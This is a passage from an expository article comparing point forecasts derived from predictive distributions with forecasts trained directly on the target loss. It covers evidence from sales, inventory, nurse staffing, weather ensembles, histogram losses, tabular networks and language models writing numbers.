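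For the derived forecasts, they trained one network per dataset by maximum likelihood. Its six outputs define a mixture of a spike at zero for days without sales, a negative binomial distribution for ordinary counts, and a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution for bursts. For each case, they took 10,000 draws from the mixture and used them to compute the best forecast for each measure.

For the direct forecasts, they trained separate networks of the same architecture on squared error, absolute error, percentage error and Huber loss. The table gives averages over 50 training runs, with the lowest figure in each row in bold. Absolute error is the total error as a share of the total outcome, and percentage error leaves out outcomes of zero.

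| Data | Measure | Derived | Direct, trained on that measure | Best of the four direct networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorita | Percentage error | **0.314** | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Favorita | Absolute error | **0.224** | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Favorita | Root mean squared error | 164.7 | 175.4 | **161.5** (absolute error) |
| M5 | Percentage error | **0.386** | 0.389 | 0.389 |
| M5 | Absolute error | 0.268 | **0.266** | **0.266** |
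| M5 | Root mean squared error | 7.21 | 7.51 | **7.05** (absolute error) |
| Bicycles | Percentage error | **0.197** | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Bicycles | Absolute error | **0.124** | 0.144 | 0.141 (Huber) |
| Bicycles | Root mean squared error | **767** | 879 | 879 |
| Gas turbine | Percentage error | 0.988 | 0.811 | **0.774** (absolute error) |
| Gas turbine | Absolute error | **0.338** | 0.339 | 0.339 |
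| Gas turbine | Root mean squared error | **1.45** | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The derived forecast beat the network trained on the same measure in ten of the twelve comparisons. Its advantage was largest on the bicycle data, which have by far the fewest records, and was under 2% for percentage and absolute error on the sales data. On the bicycle data, Awasthi and colleagues also derived the 10% and 90% quantiles from the mixture, with pinball losses 19% and 15% lower than those of networks trained directly for these quantiles.

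The direct method does better if the forecaster may choose among all four training losses, and the derived forecast then leads in eight comparisons instead of ten. On both sales datasets, the network trained on absolute error had the lowest root mean squared error, 6% to 8% below the network trained on squared error and about 2% below the mixture. A few days of enormous sales have much less influence on training with absolute error, which lowers the variance of the forecasts. The network then estimates the median, which is the wrong target for squared error, but on these datasets the lower variance probably reduced the error more than the bias increased it.

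The mixture did worst on percentage error for the gas turbine. Its score of 0.988 is barely better than the score of 1 from forecasting zero every time. The best forecast under percentage error depends heavily on the smallest outcomes. The mixture probably describes those badly because its negative binomial component produces only whole numbers, while the emission figures vary continuously and average at most about 4.3 units.

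The choice of family mattered on the Favorita data too. With the negative binomial alone, the usual distribution for counts, the derived forecast scored 0.331 on percentage error, 0.252 on absolute error and 175.5 on root mean squared error. This was worse than direct training on the first two measures and tied on the third. Adding the spike at zero improved the scores to 0.319, 0.245 and 170.0, and adding the Pareto tail gave the figures in the table.

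Awasthi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size on each dataset only for the network trained on squared error, then used those settings for every network. Tuning each network separately could have reversed the results with narrow margins. The 50 runs show how much the scores vary with the randomness of training, but not how much they would vary with other test data. Each sales test covers only 14 days, and the bicycle test covers 73.

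The experiments on the four datasets also used only neural networks, which are hard to optimize under any loss. Awasthi and colleagues advise more caution when the direct problem is easy to optimize, as in linear regression by least squares. A mixture likelihood can have several local optima, and the difficulty of finding the best one may cancel the statistical gain.

### The loss behind the winning M5 entry

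The M5 sales data come from a 2020 forecasting competition that scored entrants' predictions of 28 days of sales on a scaled squared error. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022) report in *M5 accuracy competition* that the winner averaged many sets of boosted decision trees, trained by maximizing a Tweedie likelihood. A Tweedie distribution suits daily sales because it can combine a positive probability of zero with a skewed spread of positive values.

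This looks like a victory for derived forecasts, but the trees output only a mean. With the distribution's power parameter p fixed between 1 and 2, maximizing the likelihood over the mean x is the same as minimizing

$$L(x,y)=\frac{x^{2-p}}{2-p}+\frac{y\,x^{1-p}}{p-1},$$

whose slope is (x − y)/xᵖ. This is a Bregman loss, so the mean minimizes its expected value even if sales do not follow a Tweedie distribution. By the definitions used here, the winner made direct forecasts with a training loss that differed from the target loss.

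The weight 1/xᵖ lies between the Poisson weight, 1/x, and the QLIKE weight, 1/x². At p = 1.5, an error of one unit on a product that sells 100 a day counts a thousandth as much as the same error on a product that sells one a day. The winning entry is therefore evidence for weighting records by how noisy they are, rather than for fitting a whole distribution. The evidence is weak, because competitors also differed in their inputs and in how they combined models.

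### Ordering bread

Inventory researchers can measure the cost of a forecast directly. Huber, Müller and colleagues (2019), in *A data-driven newsvendor problem*, studied daily orders for perishable goods, and Huber (2019) describes the experiment in detail in *Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods*. The data cover six kinds of bun and five kinds of bread in five stores over 88 weeks, with the last 25 weeks held out for testing. When a product sold out, Huber estimated the unmet demand from the usual pattern of sales during the day.

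He computed orders in three ways. The first forecasts mean demand by minimizing squared error, then adds a quantile of a normal distribution fitted to the forecast errors. The second uses the same mean forecast but adds a quantile of the past errors themselves, without assuming a shape for their distribution. Both give derived forecasts. The third, the direct method, trains a model on the cost of shortages and leftovers, which is proportional to pinball loss.

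The table shows the results for neural networks trained on all products and stores together, with calendar, weather and location among the inputs. Each figure is how much the average cost exceeds that of the method with the lowest cost in the whole study for that quantile.

| Quantile to order | Derived, normal errors | Derived, past errors | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.3% | **0.0%** |
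| 60% | 0.7% | 0.2% | **0.0%** |
| 70% | 0.7% | **0.3%** | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.7% | **0.4%** | 3.3% |
| 90% | **0.0%** | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| 95% | **0.0%** | 1.5% | 11.2% |

The direct method cost slightly less near the median and much more in the tail. At the 95% quantile, it cost more than exponential smoothing with normal errors, a far simpler method that uses only a product's own past sales. Exponential smoothing cost 5.7% more than the best method there. Huber tested the errors of two standard time-series methods and found them compatible with a normal distribution for only about a quarter of the series. The normal quantile still worked well at 95%, where few observations are available to estimate the tail directly.

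A scarcity of data may not be the whole explanation, since the pooled training data contain about 20,000 records, about 1,000 of them above the 95% quantile. Huber suspects that tuning the direct networks separately for each quantile and scaling their inputs differently would have helped.

The direct method did much better with linear formulas fitted to one product in one store. At the 50% quantile, its cost was 10.6% above the best, compared with 15.8% for the method that assumes normal errors and 15.6% for the one that uses past errors. As in the supermarket experiments, absolute error was the better training loss. The direct formula minimizes it, while the other two methods start from a formula fitted by squared error. The shape of the error distribution cannot account for the gap, because the method that uses past errors assumes no shape.

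Huber also varied the amount of data for the 70% quantile. With 36 days of data, the pooled neural networks' costs were 33.5% above the best with normal errors, 36.3% with past errors and 18.7% with direct training. With 78 days, all three were between 12% and 13% above it. Direct training's lead in the smaller sample runs against the theory of correctly specified families, which suggests that a derived forecast should have its greatest advantage when data are scarce.

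Overfitting is a likely reason. A network that has fitted the noise in 36 days of data makes smaller errors on those days than on later ones, so a distribution fitted to the training errors is too narrow. The orders based on normal errors covered demand on 60% of test days instead of the intended 70%. Direct training also fell short, at 63%. Exponential smoothing with normal errors, which has few parameters to overfit, was only 12.1% above the best.

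The choice between derived and direct forecasts mattered less than the quality of the underlying model. At the 70% quantile, with normal errors in both cases, exponential smoothing led to costs 7.0% above the lowest, while repeating last week's sales led to costs 37.0% above the lowest. With the full training data, costs for the three ways of using the pooled networks differed by less than one percentage point at that quantile.

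### Staffing an emergency room

Ban and Rudin, in *Big Data Newsvendor*, applied the same idea to nurse staffing, using patient counts at two-hour intervals from the emergency room of a British teaching hospital. They assumed that the hospital needs one nurse for every five patients and that an agency nurse called in at short notice costs 2.5 times as much as a regular one. The best staffing level is then the 71% quantile of the number of nurses needed.

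Ban and Rudin's derived method fits a linear formula by least squares and assumes normal errors. The direct method fits one by minimizing the staffing cost. Both use the day of the week, the time of day and recent demand, and some versions add statistics such as the average of past demand and the gaps between its ranked values. Ban and Rudin also tried a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. The table gives average costs on 672 test periods, in normalized units.

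| Inputs | Penalty | Derived | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar and recent demand | none | **1.28** | 1.33 |
| Calendar and recent demand | lasso | 1.42 | **1.34** |
| With added demand statistics | none | 12.57 | **1.46** |
| With added demand statistics | lasso | 11.95 | **1.17** |

In the simplest comparison, the derived method cost about 4% less than the direct one, a difference well within the margin of error. With the added statistics, its cost rose about tenfold, to 12.57. A few absurd staffing levels probably caused the increase, since the 95% interval is ±10.6. The problem more likely lies in the regression than in the normal distribution, because using the wrong shape for the errors would hardly raise the cost so much. The best direct result, 1.17, is 8% below the best result from regression with normal errors, but their 95% intervals overlap.

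The method with the lowest cost, 1.16, weights each past period by how closely its circumstances resemble the current ones, then chooses the staffing level with the lowest weighted cost. Ban and Rudin present it as a way of optimizing the decision from data, but the weighted past outcomes also form a predictive distribution, and the chosen staffing level is its 71% quantile. Because they set the width of the weighting by its cost on validation data, the result is close to an integrated forecast. Its low cost is therefore hard to count as evidence for either approach.

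Ban and Rudin estimate that this method would save the hospital £46,555 a year compared with staffing by day of the week, assuming regular nurses earn £25,000. They warn that another method could perform better on a different dataset.

### Do the inventory results generalize?

*A meta analysis of data-driven newsvendor approaches* supports that warning. It reports that researchers tend to test new methods on small private datasets, do not share data or code, and compare against different benchmarks. When many of these methods were tested on a large and varied dataset, the results did not support most of the recent papers' claims and sometimes contradicted them. The analysis is also a chapter of Simone de Graaf's dissertation, which covers both direct methods and methods that first estimate a conditional distribution. In *From Small to Large Data*, de Graaf concludes that the models' performance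 is not robust and recommends choosing among them with a standardized evaluation.

Forecasters can also average direct and derived estimates instead of choosing between them. *Collective Wisdom* (2025) estimates the demand quantile in several ways and chooses weights for combining the estimates. The combination improved substantially on existing approaches in simulations, and by a similar amount on one real dataset. If the fitted family is exactly right, averaging in a direct estimate cannot help in large samples, because the direct estimate behaves like the derived one plus unrelated noise. If the family is slightly wrong, an average can reduce the derived forecast's bias without taking on all of the direct forecast's variance.

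Direct methods are also attractive when the optimal decision is hard to compute even from a known distribution. If a bakery runs out of one bread, some customers buy another, so the best order for each product depends on the orders for all the others. The traditional approach estimates the distributions and the substitution rates, then searches for the most profitable set of orders. Müller, Huber and colleagues use machine learning to solve the combined problem. In their simulations, the new method beat relevant benchmarks over a wide range of costs and substitution rates when outside information affected the demand distribution, and was competitive otherwise. It also took less computing time.

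Field results usually compare an algorithm with current practice, so they cannot show whether point forecasts derived from a predictive distribution beat direct estimates. Seubert, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Making the Newsvendor Smart*, report cost savings of up to 30% over human planners at a German bakery chain with 40 outlets. An emergency department that tried prediction-driven nurse staffing cut its costs by more than $160 an hour, or about $1.4 million a year, according to Columbia Business School's *AI driven nurse staffing can cut costs and maintain patient access*.

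### The average of a weather ensemble

Weather forecasting lets us compare the two methods. A network trained on squared error forecasts the mean directly. Other networks produce an ensemble of possible weather states, which are draws from a predictive distribution, and the average of these draws is a derived forecast of the same mean.

The first generation of machine-learned weather models were trained with squared error, according to *AIFS-CRPS* (2024). The AIFS-CRPS model is an ensemble model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It takes the current weather and random noise as input, and each new draw of noise gives another possible forecast. Its developers train it with a variant of the CRPS, which compares several of these forecasts with what happened.

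This loss encourages appropriate spread as well as accuracy, as *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) explains. The method is much faster than most generative models because each ensemble member needs only one pass through the network.

Even if an ensemble's distribution is exactly right, averaging M members instead of using the exact mean raises the expected squared error by a fraction 1/M. A single member therefore has a root mean squared error 41% above that of the exact mean. The excess falls to 4.9% with ten members and 1.0% with fifty. A fair comparison with a direct forecast must therefore use the ensemble's average, preferably over many members.

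*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports the root mean squared error of the ensemble average alongside a "fair" CRPS, which removes the effect of ensemble size by leaving out the zero distance between each member and itself. For the ten sales values used earlier, with an outcome of 5, this lowers the CRPS from 1.32 to 0.91. The study does not apply a similar correction to the ensemble average's error, so that error remains slightly biased against smaller ensembles.

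For a forecast one step ahead, a perfect network that predicts the mean directly and a perfect network that generates an ensemble would give the same mean. They can differ over several steps because many weather models feed each forecast back in as the starting point for the next. Suppose tomorrow's value will be either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the following day's value will be its square, which is 1 in both cases. A network that forecasts tomorrow's mean, 0, and feeds it back in will predict 0² = 0. An ensemble carries −1 and 1 forward separately and correctly predicts 1. Training the direct network on several steps at once can reduce this error.

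Averaging too early also blurs the forecast. If a storm with winds of 20 metres per second is equally likely to pass over either of two towns, and the other will be calm, the mean wind is 10 metres per second in each. That is the best forecast for each town under squared error, but it hides that one of them will have a storm. An ensemble keeps both possibilities and can also give the probability of damaging winds.

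Ensemble models have performed very well, but mostly in comparisons with physics-based forecasts. *AIFS-CRPS* describes its model as competitive with or better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, for forecasts from days ahead to the subseasonal range. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price and colleagues (2024) report that Google DeepMind's GenCast had greater skill than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. These comparisons change the whole forecasting system, so they do not isolate the effect of the training loss. Isolating it would require training two networks with the same architecture, data and computing budget, one on squared error and the other on an ensemble score, and using the average of the second network's ensemble as its point forecast.

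### Point forecasts from time-series foundation models

Demand forecasters also use networks that output several quantiles. *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (2026) contrasts them with DeepAR, a network that estimates the parameters of an assumed distribution by maximum likelihood. The quantile networks typically predict only a fixed set of levels, but other researchers join the quantiles with splines (flexible curves) to obtain any level they need.

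Time-series foundation models have made distributional output common. These are large networks trained on many series so that they can forecast a new one with little or no further training. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, divide the range of values into bins and train a language-model architecture to predict the next bin. They score point forecasts by mean absolute scaled error, which divides the absolute error by the average error of a simple benchmark on the series' past. That divisor does not depend on the forecast, so the median of the predictive distribution minimizes the expected score, and they use it as their point forecast.

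The mean is the best point forecast if the user's loss is squared error. But in the published code for Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor to Chronos that outputs nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, the value labelled "mean" is the median. For the lognormal example from earlier sections, reporting the median raises the expected squared error by 9%. Averaging the nine quantiles instead reduces this increase to about 2%, which remains because the quantiles leave out the tails.

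A model that forecasts the median well may forecast other quantities poorly. Besher and colleagues found that the most accurate model, the best-calibrated model and the one that needs the least computation can all be different. A shop that needs the 95% quantile should therefore compare foundation models by their pinball loss at that level.

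## Evidence from neural networks and language models

Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean. Neural networks that learn a whole distribution and report only its mean often have smaller errors than networks that output the mean directly. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos drew attention to this in reinforcement learning. They likened predicting a distribution to additional tasks that help a network learn a better internal representation of its inputs.

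In 2018, Ehsan Imani and Martha White studied a similar method on ordinary prediction problems, which avoid the complications of reinforcement learning. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues extended that work in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024). They report that Jesse Farebrother and colleagues brought the method back to reinforcement learning in 2024, where it consistently improved performance across many tasks, especially for large networks.

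### Reading a mean off a histogram

The histogram loss treats the prediction of a number as a classification problem. Like TabPFN, the network outputs a probability hᵢ for each bin. It does so through a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into probabilities. For each training case, the forecaster centres a normal distribution with standard deviation σ on the observed outcome. The area of this distribution above bin i is the target probability cᵢ. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, and the forecast is the mean of the fitted histogram:

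$$\text{loss}=-\sum_i c_i\log h_i,\qquad \hat x=\sum_i h_i m_i,$$

where mᵢ is the centre of bin i.

Suppose the bins have a width of 1 and are centred on whole numbers, σ is 1, and the outcome is 3.3. The target probabilities for bins 1 to 6 are then 0.03, 0.18, 0.37, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.01, and their mean is 3.3. If the forecaster instead put all the probability in the bin that contains the outcome, the network would learn a mean of 3.0. Imani and White's normal targets can also shift the mean by up to half a bin width, but the shift is negligible unless σ is small compared with the bin width. Imani and colleagues recommend 100 bins, a σ of two bin widths, and extra bins covering 3σ beyond each end of the data.

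The smoothing makes the fitted distribution too wide. With unlimited data, the network learns the true distribution blurred by the normal one. This blurred distribution has the right mean, but its variance is too large by σ². The extra variance matters little if σ is small compared with the noise in the outcomes. Otherwise, a forecaster who reads a 90% quantile off the histogram will get a number that is too high.

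### Six possible explanations

Imani and colleagues compared training losses on four datasets, using the same network except for its output layer. The first task is to locate a CT image along the patient's body on a scale from 0 to 100. The others concern song release years, hourly bicycle rentals and a telecommunications problem called Pole. The training sets range from 12,000 to 412,000 cases. The table gives average test errors over five runs.

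| Data | Absolute error: squared-error training | Absolute error: absolute-error training | Absolute error: histogram loss | Root mean squared error: squared-error training | Root mean squared error: histogram loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT images | 0.176 | 0.162 | **0.098** | **0.267** | 0.274 |
| Songs | 6.02 | **5.67** | 5.90 | 8.69 | **8.62** |
| Bicycles | 31.0 | 27.6 | **25.5** | 48.2 | **43.7** |
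| Pole | 1.13 | 0.94 | **0.71** | **2.58** | 2.67 |

The histogram loss lowered absolute error by 44% on the CT images and 37% on Pole, compared with training on squared error. But root mean squared error is the more relevant measure for a forecaster who wants the mean, and on that measure the histogram loss was clearly better only on the song and bicycle datasets. On the CT images and Pole it was slightly worse, by less than the margin of error. The design did not favour the histogram loss, because the researchers chose the network's architecture to suit squared error and did not tune the histogram settings to each dataset.

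They then tested six possible explanations for the lower errors.

The smoothing helps because it reduces the bias from the bins. On the CT images, putting all the target probability in one bin gave an absolute error of 0.335. Splitting it between the two nearest bins, so that the target's mean equals the outcome, reduced the error to 0.103, close to the 0.098 from normal targets. This bias does not explain the advantage over squared error, which does not have it.

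The results with normal targets do not support a trade-off between bias and variance as the reason the bins help. If the bins helped by limiting how closely the network could fit noise, adding more of them should eventually lower the training error and raise the test error. Instead, results hardly changed beyond 30 bins, and the two errors rose and fell together as σ changed.

Bellemare attributed the improvement to a better internal representation. To test this, the researchers froze all but the output layer of a network trained with the histogram loss, then retrained that layer on squared error. The absolute error on the CT images was 2.54, far worse than the 0.176 of a network trained on squared error throughout. Freezing a squared-error network and retraining its output layer with the histogram loss gave 0.187. When they started from the other network's representation but let all the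 layers keep learning, the errors were close to those of ordinary training. Training a squared-error network to predict the histogram as an extra task did not help either.

The histogram loss had a larger advantage over squared error when the data were corrupted, but absolute error was even more robust to the corruption. Because the histogram loss also beat absolute error on three of the four original datasets, resistance to outliers cannot fully explain its advantage. Networks trained with the histogram loss were also less sensitive to small changes in their inputs, which in classification tends to accompany better results on new data.

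Imani and colleagues favour the explanation that the histogram loss is easier to optimise. Its slope with respect to the score for bin i is hᵢ − cᵢ, which lies between −1 and 1, whereas the slope of squared error grows with the error. In their experiments, the histogram loss reduced the training error much faster, and its slopes fluctuated less.

An experiment with sine curves supports this. The network had to fit 500 points on a noiseless curve, so there was no spread to learn. It still trained faster with the histogram loss when the curve oscillated quickly, even after the researchers picked the best of five step sizes for each loss. It also trained faster with the histogram loss when they moved the curve away from zero, but standardising the outcomes, as many forecasters do, would remove that advantage.

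Part of the gain comes from the output layer rather than the loss. Imani and colleagues also trained a network with the same histogram output on the squared error of its mean, which makes its forecasts integrated ones. This achieved about 70% of the histogram loss's reduction in absolute error on the CT images, and between 19% and 35% on the other datasets. The mean of a histogram output can be a curved function of the last layer's features, so it is more flexible than an ordinary single-number output, which is a linear function of them. This flexibility probably explains why, with the earlier layers fixed at random values, the absolute error was 2.7 with the histogram loss and 9.3 with squared error. Both problems are convex in that case, so neither has poor local minima.

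They conclude that the gains come from better optimisation, not from modelling extra information, although they call their optimisation results preliminary. These gains differ from the statistical advantage of maximum likelihood, which comes from using the shape of the noise. If they are right, the gains should depend on how hard a model is to train.

Their tests on data from electricity transformers partly support that. The task was to forecast oil temperature 96 steps ahead on four series. Compared with training on squared error, the histogram loss gave a lower average squared error on all four series for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), but a higher one on all four for a transformer network, the architecture behind language models. For a simple linear model, the histogram loss gave an error between two and ten times as high. The linear model trained on squared error had the lowest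 error on every series.

In a test of predicting future scores in 55 Atari games from screen images, the histogram loss gave lower errors in most games. A program that had already learned to play supplied the games, so the task was ordinary prediction. The evidence was strong for absolute error (p < 0.00001) and moderate for root mean squared error (p = 0.03).

### Eighteen losses after careful tuning

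A new loss can look better than squared error because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*. They compared 18 ways of training a plain neural network on 41 tabular datasets, allowing each combination up to 100 tuning trials within 24 hours. They retrained the best settings with 15 random seeds and measured root mean squared error on test data.

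Most of the alternatives did not consistently beat squared error. The three that did better overall were two kinds of smoothed histogram, including Imani and White's, and a network that predicts many quantiles. The quantile network trains on the average pinball loss and uses the average of its quantiles as its estimate of the mean. The integrated method that had done well on the CT images, which trains on the squared error of a histogram's mean, was not among the three.

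The next experiments used the histogram loss and the quantile network with three more advanced architectures. The table gives the median reduction in root mean squared error compared with squared-error training of the same architecture, followed by wins, ties and losses over the 41 datasets. A method wins on a dataset if its average error plus one standard deviation across seeds is below the average error of squared-error training.

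| Architecture | Reduction, histogram loss | Reduction, averaged quantiles | Wins / ties / losses, histogram loss | Wins / ties / losses, averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | **0.65%** | 0.55% | 19 / 17 / 5 | 21 / 15 / 5 |
| TabM | 0.54% | **0.58%** | 17 / 19 / 5 | 20 / 16 / 5 |
| RealMLP | 0.12% | **0.40%** | 13 / 17 / 11 | 20 / 16 / 5 |
| TabPack | 0.06% | **0.46%** | 8 / 20 / 13 | 18 / 21 / 2 |

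The averaged quantiles won more often than they lost on every architecture. The histogram loss helped about as much on two architectures but gave almost no gain on RealMLP and TabPack, and on TabPack it lost more often than it won. The standard deviations reflect only the randomness of training. Each dataset had a single train-test split, so some wins and losses might change with another split.

Root mean squared error includes noise that no forecast can remove, so a small percentage reduction can mean a much larger reduction in avoidable error. For example, if noise makes up 90% of the mean squared error, lowering the root mean squared error by 0.5% removes about a tenth of the avoidable part. The effect of averaging quantiles varies between datasets. With AdamW, a standard optimisation algorithm, averaged quantiles lowered the error on Californian house prices from 0.280 to 0.259 but raised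 it on aerofoil noise from 1.85 to 1.91.

Changing the optimiser reduced the error more than changing the loss did. Switching the plain network from AdamW to the newer Muon optimiser, and keeping squared error as the loss, reduced the error by a median of 1.50%. Keeping AdamW and switching the loss reduced it by 0.78% with the histogram loss and 0.67% with quantiles. Making both changes reduced it by 2.34% with the histogram loss and 2.18% with quantiles, so the distributional losses still helped with the better optimiser.

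A single normal distribution with a learned variance performed worse than a grid of quantiles. On the plain network, training with its likelihood gave a median gain of 0.25%, with 10 wins, 23 ties and 8 losses. Seitzer's correction, which limits the influence of the fitted variance on the mean, raised this only to 0.32%, with 12 wins, 21 ties and 8 losses.

### Noisy and quiet cases need different stopping times

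Forecasters usually stop training a network when its error on held-out validation data stops improving. Rudenko and colleagues found that the best moment to stop depends on how noisy a case is. They built a dataset of 20,000 training cases with known noise levels and tested the network against the true mean. The network did relatively better on noisy cases early in training and on low-noise cases later. It began fitting the noise in the noisy cases before it had finished learning the pattern in the low-noise ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave every case the same amount of noise.

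To measure the effect on real data, they sorted the cases in the seven largest datasets into five groups by estimated noise and chose a separate stopping time for each group. This reduced the quantile network's error by a median of 0.18%, with three wins, four ties and no losses. Random groups of the same size gave no improvement. The gain was much larger on some datasets, including 4.9% on store sales from the Rossmann drugstore chain and 2.4% on the time San Francisco takes to issue building permits.

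Storing several versions of a network and choosing among them for each case is impractical, so Rudenko and colleagues propose a loss that adapts to the noise. Like the histogram loss, it replaces each observed outcome y with a normal distribution centred on y. The network also learns the width σ of that distribution for each case:

$$\text{loss}=\tfrac12 D^2\big(F,\;N(y,\sigma^2)\big)+\lambda\sigma.$$

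Here F is the network's predictive distribution, D² is a squared distance between distributions, and the last term discourages excessive smoothing. If σ were zero, half of D² would be the CRPS. In noisy cases the network learns a larger σ, which reduces each outcome's influence on the forecast and delays overfitting.

On the 28 datasets with at least 1,000 training cases, replacing ordinary quantile training with the new loss raised the median gain over squared error from 0.39% to 0.97% on TabM and from 0.35% to 0.82% on RealMLP. On TabPack, the gain rose only from 0.22% to 0.25%. The RealMLP version needed an additional penalty to estimate the noise reliably. With one fixed σ for all cases, the gain on RealMLP was only 0.14%, so the benefit there depends on adapting the smoothing to each case.

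### When a language model writes the forecast

A language model writes a number one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a digit. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up a number gives the probability of that number. The model therefore has a predictive distribution even if its user sees only one answer.

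Users often choose greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. It approximates the most likely answer, so it suits a loss that rewards only exact matches. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model predicting how many stars a reviewer gave a keyboard. The model assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three and 0.4 to five. The most likely answer is five, with an expected absolute error of 1.8, but the median, three, has an expected absolute error of only 1.4. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean, 3.2, with an expected loss of 2.76, compared with 6.0 for five stars.

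Greedy decoding can even miss the most likely number. Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time gives 30 a probability of 0.4, and 28 and 29 a probability of 0.3 each. The first digit is then more likely to be 2 than 3, so greedy decoding produces 28 or 29.

Lukasik and colleagues instead draw 16 answers from the model and report their mean or median, depending on the loss. They tested this on PaLM-2, a family of Google models from 2023, without further training. One task was to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, scored by root mean squared error. The other was to predict an Amazon review's star rating, scored by absolute error. Each test used 1,500 examples.

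| Task | Model size | Greedy answer | Mean or median of 16 samples | Same, with sharpened probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (mean) | smallest | 1.078 | **1.007** | 1.028 |
| Sentence similarity (mean) | medium | 0.685 | **0.641** | 0.649 |
| Sentence similarity (mean) | largest | 0.628 | **0.580** | 0.610 |
| Star rating (median) | smallest | 0.495 | 0.493 | **0.474** |
| Star rating (median) | medium | 0.301 | 0.299 | **0.285** |
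| Star rating (median) | largest | 0.294 | 0.298 | **0.291** |

The last column sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the fourth power, which gives likely answers more weight. For sentence similarity, the plain mean was 6% to 8% better than the greedy answer, and sharpening reduced that gain. For star ratings, the plain median hardly helped, and the small improvements required sharpening. Sharpening would not help if the model's probabilities were accurate, so its distribution of star ratings was probably too spread out.

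The researchers report that the benefit shrinks as models grow. This fits the star ratings, where the largest model's answers varied much less than the smallest model's. When nearly all the samples agree, their mean, median and mode are almost the same. But on sentence similarity, the largest model's answers still varied considerably, and averaging helped it as much as it helped the smallest. A few samples are often enough. In a test with mildly sharpened sampling, the average of two answers already beat greedy decoding at every model size, and averaging more than eight brought little further improvement.

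When there are few possible answers, the forecaster can compute the model's probability for each instead of sampling. Lukasik and colleagues tried this for sentence similarity, with 11 values from 0 to 5, using another family of models, FLAN-T5. On the largest of these models, the mean calculated from the probabilities had an error of 0.741, compared with 0.713 for the greedy answer and 0.676 for the average of samples. Sampling can also produce likely values that fall between the 11 candidates.

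The mean can still be a poor forecast if training has given the model a poor distribution. As *TRACT* (2025) explains, Lukasik and colleagues later trained models directly on the squared error of that mean:

$$\Big(y-\sum_{v} v\,p(v)\Big)^2,$$

where v runs over the possible numbers and p(v) is the probability that the model writes v. This is another integrated forecast. The model keeps a distribution over numbers, but training judges only its mean, so the rest of the distribution may be wrong.

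### Predicting one digit at a time

Ordinary training on text does not reflect distances between numbers. If the right answer is 100, the answers 200 and 900 each have one wrong digit, although the second error is eight times as large. Some researchers have added penalties for the distance between digits. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) argues that these penalties apply to one token at a time and do not measure the error in the complete number.

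A model trained with cross-entropy can nevertheless learn the correct distribution if it is flexible enough and has enough data. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, analyse how much data it needs. They use an ordinary network to process the inputs and attach a small network that outputs digits. For outcomes between 0 and 1, written in binary, the first digit identifies which half of the range the outcome is in, the second identifies which half of that half, and so on. K digits therefore define a histogram with 2ᴷ bins.

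For a smooth density f and N training outcomes, the expected squared distance between the fitted and true densities, integrated over the range, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{12\cdot 4^K}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy+\frac{2^K}{N}.$$

The first term is the bias from bins that are too wide, and the second is the variance from too few outcomes in each bin. For a bell-shaped density centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1, the best choice is five digits (32 bins) with 16,384 outcomes and four digits (16 bins) with 1,024.

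The formula applies to a histogram output as well as to digits. But in Song and Bahri's simulations, the digit-writing network did better than the formula predicts when it had many bins and little data. They suggest that the network tends to learn smooth distributions and so does not reproduce every gap in a sparse histogram. On 11 real datasets, both versions of their digit-writing network assigned higher likelihood to the test outcomes than a histogram output did. A mixture of normal distributions was the best method on some of these datasets and by far the worst on others.

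The evidence on point forecasts is less clear. With up to 10,000 training cases, the digit-writing network beat a single output trained on squared error on most of the real datasets tested. But the comparison used rank correlation, which measures only whether the forecasts are in the right order and would not change if every forecast were 10 too high. When Rudenko and colleagues compared root mean squared error after tuning, some losses stood out, but neither version of the digit-writing network did.

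Writing predictions as digits may be more useful when outcomes have very different scales. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) describes models trained on several collections of neural-network designs at once, with performance scores of roughly 80 to 100 in one collection and 0 to 1 in another. On 512 test designs from one collection, the rank correlation was 0.80 for a model that writes digits and 0.48 for one trained on squared error. Rescaling the scores within each collection removed most of this difference, raising the squared-error model's correlation to 0.72.

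Writing numbers in scientific notation lets one model cover any scale, but a single wrong token in the exponent can make a forecast a thousand times too large. If a model makes that mistake once in a thousand answers, its expected forecast doubles. Song and Bahri found that averaging more samples can increase the error, because it raises the chance of including an absurd one. Training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on every digit reduced the problem. The median is also safe if the user's loss is absolute error. Discarding all extreme samples is riskier when the user needs the mean, since real outcomes can be extreme too.

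### Rewarding a set of forecasts

Reinforcement learning lets developers train a language model on the numbers it writes instead of individual digits. The simplest reward is the negative squared error of each answer. The average squared error of a set of answers equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so this reward pushes all the answers towards one value. With perfect training that value would be the true mean, but the model's answers would no longer show any uncertainty.

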